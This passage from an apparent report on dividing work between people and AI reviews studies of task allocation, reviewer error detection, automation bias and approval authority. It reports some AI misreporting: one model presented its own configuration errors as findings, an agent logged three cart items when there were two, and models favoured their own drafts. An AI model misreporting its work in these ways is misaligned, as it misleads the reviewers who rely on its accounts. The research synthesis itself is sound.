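| 5. Assess whether the lateness is a material breach | AI drafts, lawyer redrafts | Lawyer in charge | Criteria that change during the work | Lawyer in charge |
| 6. Calculate the cost of ending the contract wrongly | AI | Software and an accountant | A recalculation, and evidence for each input | Nobody |
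| 7. Format the memo and number the cross-references | AI | Software | The memo itself | Nobody |
| 8. Recommend what to do | AI lists the options, lawyer chooses | Lawyer in charge | The results of the earlier steps | Lawyer for the advice, client for any notice to the supplier |

Step 7 doesn't need a human reviewer because software can test every cross-reference and a formatting mistake does little harm. Step 3 takes the AI about as little time as step 7, but a badly framed question would waste much of the work that follows, so the firm should have a second lawyer review the question before anyone starts searching for cases.

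An objective test covers only part of step 6. If the bakery buys £40,000 of flour a month and the supplier makes a 15% profit on it, the lost profit over 30 months is £180,000. Anyone can check the multiplication, but the 15% is an assumption about the supplier's business, and at 25% the figure would be £300,000. The accountant's time is better spent checking the profit margin than the arithmetic.

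The split fails at step 5. The lawyer asks for a draft on whether four late deliveries amount to a material breach, and plans to check that it states the legal test correctly and deals with the arguments on both sides. The draft does both, but it also mentions in passing that the bakery accepted every late delivery and paid in full. The lawyer realises that the dispute may depend on whether the bakery gave up its right to complain. Although the draft meets the lawyer's criteria, it is the wrong memo, and the lawyer now has to reframe the question, order new searches and ask the client whether anyone complained by phone.

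Weiss treats this as a normal part of working with AI when the expert's knowledge is still tacit. Seeing how the output departs from what they wanted changes experts' understanding of the task. Weiss advises loose instructions at first because tight ones make these surprises easier to miss. Gren and Dobslaw report that systems typically needed three to five rounds of revision to satisfy the experts. The early rounds dealt with basic problems such as missing sources, and the later ones with tone, qualifications and unusual cases.

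The firm should plan for several rounds at step 5 and expect the lawyer to do some of the drafting. Reading the draft may change the lawyer's criteria for the worse, perhaps because a fluent argument about lateness makes the original question seem sufficient. If the lawyer writes down the criteria before opening the draft and gives a reason for each later change, a colleague could at least see such a shift.

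### Scoring tasks across the economy

Gan used a language model to score 19,265 task statements from about 800 occupations on a scale from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution). The model did not see the job titles. The scoring instructions separate this scale from whether the work is routine. In their examples, a complex and unusual heart operation scores 90 because the surgeon is performing a procedure, while inspecting welds against a specification scores 12, even if the work is repetitive, because the inspector is judging someone else's work.

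The four human coders disagreed so much that even a perfect measure would have correlated with their average at only about 0.89, compared with the model's 0.81. Two coders typically differed by 24 points on the same statement, and the four coders' average scores across the sample ranged from 56 to 74. Gan also found that the model matched the average of any three coders better than the fourth coder did. The model's score is therefore a good summary of average opinion, though individuals draw the distinction quite differently.

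In a separate run, the model scored whether a current AI system could do each task to a professional standard:

| Task | Execution score | AI capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Enter tax return information into computers | 100 | 88 |
| Check completed work for spelling, grammar and format | 10 | 90 |
| Review manuscripts for publication | 5 | 82 |
| Clean shelves, counters and tables | 100 | 2 |
| Observe nurses and visit patients to ensure proper care | 10 | 5 |

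Across white-collar occupations, the two scores had a correlation of −0.35, meaning that jobs with more evaluation tended to contain somewhat more work that AI could do. The human coders did not check the capability scores, though these correlate at 0.80 with an earlier measure of how exposed white-collar occupations are to AI. If the scores are roughly right, there is no good reason to assume that AI can't do a task just because the task consists of judging.

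The scores cannot show which division suits a task. Gan deliberately left law, licensing and accountability out of the capability scale, and neither scale measures how easily a reviewer could spot or undo a mistake. Entering tax information scores 100 and 88, but those scores don't show whether a reviewer would notice two swapped digits. Gan also assumes in the economic model that people will keep some evaluation work however capable AI becomes, because someone has to certify results and accept liability. That may be true, but the scores do not test it. The scores also don't show that AI is taking over execution. White-collar occupations with more execution have grown more slowly since 2012, long before chatbots, and Gan found no break in the pattern after 2022.

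### Experiments on people and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but it usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

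| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing a text | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Tasks where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| Tasks where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| Subtasks assigned in advance to people or AI | +0.22 (not clearly different from zero) |

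Two of the experiments show how the result depends on whether the person or the AI does better alone. When sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who are good at a task may also be good at recognising when the AI is wrong, while those who are bad at it will sometimes overrule correct advice.

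In most of the decision experiments, the AI gave a recommendation and a person made the final choice, which is close to prepare-and-approve. The results are a reason not to use this division only to improve accuracy when the AI is already better than the person, a situation that has become more common since 2023. They matter less when the law requires a person to decide, because the person working with AI should then be compared with the person working alone. The experiments measured only task performance, so they cannot show whether an accountable approver brings other benefits.

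The last row of the table is the most relevant to the legal memo but has the weakest evidence, because only three of the experiments assigned subtasks in advance. Jain and colleagues later found that dividing ratings between people and an AI worked better than using either alone, which supports assigning work in advance. But their study divided many similar judgements, whereas the steps of a memo differ in kind and depend on one another, so the evidence for dividing a complex expert task this way is still thin.

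### Where AI judgement is strong and weak

A common rule of thumb is that AI should execute and people should keep the judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one kind of judgement, the choice of experiments in AI research. Its eight tasks included selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The AI model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts also took part, with the same coding system and computing budget, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

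The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone made little difference. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn separated designing from coding to measure judgement. When an earlier model, Opus 4.8, did both, it performed about as well as when it directed a separate coder.

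Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify, with a fast and reliable score for each attempt. When they tested two earlier Claude models on four of the tasks without access to the scoring, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The benchmark does not test how well models or experts choose which problem to study.

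Some tasks are still too hard for AI even when the results can be scored clearly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that inventing a method is still much harder for AI than choosing the next experiment.

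Some research judgements also depend on what the researchers want. *rTaste (2026)* asked models to propose small experiments based on a recent paper. The models differed more in the kind of experiment they proposed than in how often their proposals were sound. GPT-6 Astra went beyond the paper more often than Claude Opus 5.5 and set stricter tests, which passed less often. A research group has to decide which kind of experiment it prefers, and it cannot decide this by measuring soundness.

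In an October round of tests at Epoch AI, a research organisation, six models attempted 11 tasks from its employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks involving judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

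*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of the six models Epoch tested met its employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, however, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference should not choose which drafts a person sees. The results reflect one organisation's standards on a small set of tasks, but those tasks are closer to ordinary expert work than most benchmarks are.

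These results show that AI can judge very well when it gets quick and reliable feedback, but currently does worse at deciding what a result means or which result matters. They therefore don't support giving all judgement to people. For the bakery's memo, the AI could reasonably use the results of each search to choose the next one, while the lawyer decides which cases the argument should rest on. This division applies findings from AI research to law, where nobody has run the same test.

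The boundary between what AI can and cannot do also moves quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. An organisation that assigns work to people only because AI cannot yet do it will have to revisit the decision often. Better models do not affect assignments based on a person's right to decide, such as the bakery's decision whether to end its own contract.

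### Moving human work to the specification

When AI supplies a machine-checked proof, people's work shifts to the specification, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

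One of the proofs covers a library for RISC-V computer chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs (those that do one thing at a time) built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A developer who wants to rely on this has to know whether their own program runs several threads or accepts larger inputs. They also have to consider other kinds of failure, because a program with no memory errors can still return the wrong answer.

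In some cases, Claude found bugs and patched them before writing the proof. A patch may break other people's programs if they relied on the old behaviour, so the library's maintainers still have to approve it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

Outside software, experts usually have to write the specification in ordinary language and test cases. Gren and Dobslaw argue that experts in the subject should be responsible for it, because technical staff often cannot see what is missing. For example, human resources staff might require certain answers about company policy to include advice to consult an HR expert, even when the answers are already accurate. An engineer checking only for accuracy would approve those answers without the advice. Gren and Dobslaw also found that preparing the documents and tests adds to experts' work before reducing it, and that few people have both the subject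 knowledge and the skill to maintain a set of tests.

AI can help draft the specification too. In one of Gren and Dobslaw's examples, a system for patient intake forms suggests test cases to the expert, such as a patient with several insurers or a child whose parents are divorced. The expert can easily say whether each case belongs, but must also think of cases the system did not suggest.

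## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others, so the value of human review at a step depends on which errors that step tends to produce. An overall catch rate can be misleading.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say "yes". The simplest version, applied to review, assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion follows a bell curve for correct outputs and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to reject outputs.

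In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) report both rates needed to calculate d′. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves, from 1 to 5 on each of ten criteria. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away, and analysed 26 of these. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the false scores and rejected 10% of the correct ones.

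In a bell curve, 10% of cases lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the criterion was 1.28 above the average correct score. 44% of cases lie more than 0.15 above the average, so the criterion was 0.15 above the average false score. The two averages were 1.28 − 0.15 = 1.13 apart, which is d′. With that sensitivity, an expert comparing one false score with one correct score should find the false one more suspicious about 79% of the time. The measured figure was 77%, so the bell curves fit these data reasonably well.

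The same experts could have caught far more by rejecting more readily:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts as they behaved | 44% | 10% | 1.13 |
| The same experts with a much lower criterion | 90% | 56% | 1.13 |
| Someone who rejects nine outputs in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Two reviewers can both catch 90% of faults even if one of them cannot tell good outputs from faulty ones and rejects 90% of everything. An organisation can catch more faults by asking reviewers to reject more readily, but they will then also reject more good outputs. It can also raise d′ (reviewers' ability to tell faulty outputs from good ones) by giving them something that makes faults stand out, such as the source. When reviewers don't know what kind of error to expect, they apply the same criterion to every kind, so differences in catch rate between kinds mostly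 reflect differences in d′.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In the experiment where physicians missed two thirds of faulty drafts, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

- a misspelled medicine name;
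- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to the PcMED Project, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of the four drafts, and only five flagged the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited it but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the facts. Afterwards, 75% of the physicians rated the drafts safe to use.

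The study planted only four errors, but that is enough to show that practising physicians can overlook dangerous mistakes in plausible drafts. How often they do is less certain. Five catches out of 20 is 25%, but with so few physicians the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 47%. Recruiting more physicians would narrow that range, but four errors would still be too few to compare types of error. The study also provides little evidence about d′, because a physician who edits a correct draft may simply prefer different wording.

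### Wrong statements and omissions

A reviewer can check whether a statement is true. But an omission leaves no text to examine, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, so the reviewer has to know what should have been there.

Omissions are common in clinical notes written by AI scribes. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained invented information, while 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts contained information that the notes left out. About 44% of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists another evaluation, in which 25 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries had omissions and 2 had inventions.

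These counts depend heavily on the standard used to judge errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Omissions made up 23.1% of the failures, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits. Fox and colleagues used AI reviewers to verify suspected errors. One of these reviewers upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A good note leaves out much of what people say in a consultation, and clinicians may disagree about what belongs in it.

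AI reviewers are much worse at finding omissions than at finding wrong statements. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested eight designs of AI reviewer on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The reviewers correctly identified the flawed note 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

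Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped the AI detect omissions. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Another caught 24.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so the first version catches more mainly because it rejects notes more readily.

The same trade-off appears in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), where three AI models checked lists of acceptable answers. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had added, but found only 10% and 15% of the entries the researchers had removed. The largest model found 37.5% of the missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions per complete list, compared with about one for the smaller models.

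It is less clear whether people, like AI reviewers, miss omissions more often than objective errors. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify. But Fox and colleagues note that Biro's physicians caught both kinds of error about equally often, and conclude that the difference seems characteristic of AI reviewers. That comparison rests on four drafts, too few to settle the matter. The physicians could also see the patient's message, which included the symptoms missing from the draft. A doctor who signs a scribe's notes at the end of the day may have little more than memory to check them against, and could easily do worse.

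Clinicians' own reports don't help much in working out which errors reviewers catch and which they miss, because they include only the errors that the clinicians noticed. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44% of 141 UK general practitioners who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Fox and colleagues, 31 physicians piloted a scribe and reported accidental omissions in 18% of the 356 notes they rated.

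### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

Sometimes the AI offers a suggestion about a case that the reviewer can examine directly. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing them. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

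| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that when the AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, even very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, chose the wrong category more often than the right one.

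Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided. The gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the radiologists would probably have misjudged some of the 12 images anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong far more often than systems in clinical use are. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

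A later experiment, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, did include unaided readings. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On the 14 cancers that the system failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less. This is good evidence of automation bias when the system leaves a cancer unmarked, though the group was small and the researchers had filled the test set with AI errors.

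On 14 healthy cases that the system had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. In the second round, when they had AI, they raised fewer alarms both on these cases and on the cancers the system had failed to mark. Part of the fall in detected cancers may have come from readers needing stronger evidence to raise an alarm in that round, with the missing marks adding to the fall.

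False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the clearest "nothing unusual" rating in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same cases without AI. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had only about three readers, so individual differences could explain much of the contrast.

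Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

### Large and small errors

Dong and colleagues measured the size of each planted error as the distance between the AI's original score and the false one. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The same 10% false-alarm rate applies to all three figures, so larger errors were easier to tell from correct scores, and the experts had not simply become stricter. But they still missed nearly half of the four-point errors, which turn the worst score into the best on the five-point scale.

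Reviewers tend to catch errors that look implausible. O´Kane and colleagues mention speech-recognition software that turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that, because ten minutes makes no sense. If the software had written 12 hours, the sentence would have looked normal. Errors that look small can still do great harm, since a few wrong letters in a medicine's name could lead a patient to the wrong drug. A catch rate that counts all errors equally may therefore be a poor measure of the share of harm that reviewers prevent.

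After seeing the AI's scores, experts in the EduPanel study revised their own in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was false and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a problem without changing their rating. But an expert who has already given a sensible score has no reason to change it after seeing a false one from the AI. The low revision rate would be more worrying if the experts had started from the AI's scores, as a doctor starts from a drafted reply. Scoring the videos first and hearing that the assistant could be wrong probably also helped the experts catch errors.

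### Slips inside a reasonable process

When an AI agent works through many steps, the reviewer usually sees a trace, a record of what the agent did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these traces to check answers from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

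In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks, including calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study tested three shorter ways to present the trace: a flowchart of the steps, a written explanation linked to evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

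Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent that misreads one price follows the same plan as an agent that reads it correctly. A reviewer who sees only the plan cannot tell the two apart, so d′ is zero. The error appears only in the details of one step, which a summary short enough to read comfortably may omit.

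A wrong approach is easier to notice if the reviewer already has another one in mind. Some participants became suspicious when the agent did something they would not have done, and one caught a wrong answer because the agent had skipped a criterion in the question. But 15 of the 20 physicians missed that the reply about a stomach bug was wrong from the start, perhaps because its advice made sense for the illness it assumed. None of these experiments compared catch rates for slips and wrong approaches, so the evidence that slips are harder to catch comes mostly from what participants said.

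For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
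| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants no longer rejected any correct answers. They caught as many errors as before and were more confident when they missed one. The display showed a green tick for each requirement the agent counted as met, and the researchers deliberately kept the tick when the agent was wrong. Participants also tended to check what was easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, when the error was somewhere else.

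With 24 wrong answers per display, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The time saved is also uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero. Small studies like these are more useful for learning how people make mistakes, such as by trusting a sensible plan, than for measuring how often they make them.

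### Errors that only the source reveals

Reviewers cannot catch some errors by rereading the AI's output, because nothing in it looks wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

AI scribes make similar mistakes. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The clinician who took the call can recognise this as false, but another doctor who reads the note later has no reason to doubt it. The scribes also sometimes recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had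 explicitly retracted it, and a reader would need the recording or transcript to discover that.

Reviewers sometimes miss an error because they don't know the subject well enough. One of the EduPanel videos placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells actually copy their DNA before meiosis begins. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that an expert could verify from the video itself. The 44% catch rate therefore applies only to such errors, and the rate for errors that depend on outside knowledge is probably lower.

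Review can work very well when errors are easy to see. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be partly because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense. A language model that summarises a conversation writes fluent sentences whether or not they are true, so a reviewer has fewer such clues.

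Access to the source helps only if reviewers use it. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants could browse the web freely, and many checked an answer by doing the task themselves. Several wanted a quicker way to check because they would not do that in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### Frequent and rare faults

Most experiments give reviewers far more errors to find than ordinary work does. In a Swedish screening trial described by Sánchez, radiologists found cancer in about five or six of every 1,000 women, but 40 of the 60 cases in the eye-tracking experiment were cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases. Four of the 18 drafts in Biro's study were faulty, and a health system would be unlikely to keep using software that made serious errors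 at that rate.

One way rare faults can lower the catch rate is by causing attention to lapse. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If that happens with 4 faulty drafts in 18, it could be worse with 4 in 1,800. Lapses reduce d′ because the reviewer no longer takes in the details that distinguish a bad draft from a good one.

The other is that reviewers raise the criterion, which can be entirely rational. Suppose a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises total harm, measured in standard deviations above the average correct output:

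criterion = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Here β is the number of correct outputs for each faulty one, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. If one output in ten is faulty, β is 9 × 1/10 = 0.9. If one in 100 is faulty, β is 9.9. A reviewer as sensitive as the EduPanel experts, with a d′ of 1.13, would do best as follows:

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
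|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 74% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 0.5% |

The second reviewer is just as able and attentive as the first, but lets 93% of the faults through because, if they were stricter, nearly all of their rejections would be mistaken. Telling them to be stricter would therefore do more harm than good, unless misses are much worse than the example assumes. Only a higher d′ would help. AI reviewers face the same difficulty. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rate in radiology reports at 3% to 5%. It describes an AI pipeline for finding these errors, where improvements raised the share of correct flags from 6.3% to 15.9%, which still left about five in six flags wrong.

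Few researchers have the resources to test people at realistic error rates. If one output in 100 were faulty, a reviewer would have to check about 2,600 outputs to encounter as many errors as each EduPanel expert did in 12 videos.

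## Approving plans, actions and finished work

Approval settles who is responsible for a decision, even when nobody has checked it. If a bakery's director signs a notice ending a flour contract without reading it, the supplier can still rely on the signature, and the bakery's owners know who approved the notice. But organisations usually also expect approval to stop bad decisions, so the approver needs to know enough to refuse them.

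### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can always overrule the recommendation. A superior who knows what the projects are worth picks the best one, but it is sensible for one who doesn't know to rubber-stamp the recommendation, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. The superior still ratifies the decision, in Fama and Jensen's terms, but has no influence on it.

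Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the superior's expected gain is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

B is the value of the best project to the superior. E is the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. α measures how well their interests match, as the share of B that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. Suppose B is £100,000 and e is 90%:

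| Approver's chance of being informed (E) | Decisions the preparer settles | Expected gain if α is 70% | Expected gain if α is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | £92,600 | £97,100 |
| 20% | 72% | £70,400 | £88,400 |

The approver has the same formal authority in both rows. If they become too busy to investigate, they lose most of their control, but they lose less money when the preparer's favourite option is nearly as good for them as the best one.

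In the model, better AI may also lead to less checking, because the benefit of investigating is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 70% and e at 90%, each extra percentage point of E is worth £370. With α at 95% and e at 98%, it is worth only £69. An approver who trusts a capable system therefore has good reason to investigate less, but will then know less when the system makes a bad recommendation. Aghion and Tirole also show that people investigate less thoroughly when they have less time to decide.

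In a company of people, overloading the superior has one advantage, which is that subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect fewer to be overruled. Software doesn't need this encouragement, so a firm that has one person approve the work of twenty AI agents loses control without gaining initiative. The model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. An AI system can produce a confident recommendation that is wrong, so an approver who defers to it may not be deferring to better information.

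Responsibility can follow either formal or real authority. Aghion and Tirole describe a view among legal specialists that company directors should be more liable when they oversee fewer activities, because they then have more real control over each. By the same reasoning, a doctor with forty drafts to approve in a morning should bear less of the blame for a missed fault than a doctor with two, even though both have formal authority over the replies they sign. Whoever set the workload should bear more of the blame.

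### Deciding by choosing the options

The preparer also influences a decision by choosing what to pass on. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate can report any part of what they have learned. If their interests differ enough from the superior's, they may hold back information that would help the superior overrule them. An AI system can influence a decision in the same way without that motive, because every list of options leaves something out.

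In the last step of the bakery's memo, the AI lists the options and the lawyer chooses. Suppose the AI lists only two options, which are to end the contract now and risk a claim of £180,000, or to keep buying from an unreliable supplier for another 30 months. The lawyer weighs them carefully and recommends keeping the contract. That is a good choice between the two, but the AI left out a better option. The bakery could also warn the supplier in writing that it will treat any further late delivery as a serious breach, which would keep the flour coming and might strengthen the bakery's case later.

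Framing can have a similar effect. The memo could state that the bakery would probably win in court, or that it has a one in three chance of owing £180,000. Both statements can be true at once, so a reviewer who checks only for accuracy would approve either, but a cautious client may well respond to them differently.

Aghion and Tirole mention that an uninformed superior can still use formal authority if the subordinate can supply evidence that the superior can verify. The superior can withhold approval until the evidence rules out the harmful projects. The lawyer could similarly refuse any list that leaves out the option of doing nothing, or the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them. This would not reveal an option that the AI never generated, so the lawyer should also write down a few options before opening the list.

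### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, an action waits until someone approves it, while under management by exception it goes ahead unless someone objects. The difference matters most when the overseer is not paying attention, because the work then stops under consent but continues under exception. A request that counts as approved after 24 hours without an answer is therefore management by exception, even if the screen has an "Approve" button.

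Consent is safer only if people understand what they are agreeing to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each scenario, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to the difficulty of predicting what it would do next. Both problems are likely to be worse with an AI agent, which can respond to the same request in many different ways.

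In management by exception, it is hard to know when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions. A controller who steps in early may have little evidence of a problem, but waiting for clearer evidence leaves less time to solve it.

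Stopping work already under way also costs money, so the overseer will reasonably let some mistakes stand. Aghion and Tirole call a version of this arrangement "contingent delegation". If reversing a project costs £20,000, the overseer has no reason to reverse one that is worth £15,000 less than the best alternative. Management by exception therefore suits work that is cheap to undo, while requiring consent is worth the delay when an action is expensive or impossible to reverse.

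### What each unit of approval shows

An organisation can ask for approval of a plan, of each action, or of the finished work. Each shows the approver something different.

| Unit | What the approver sees | What stays hidden | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
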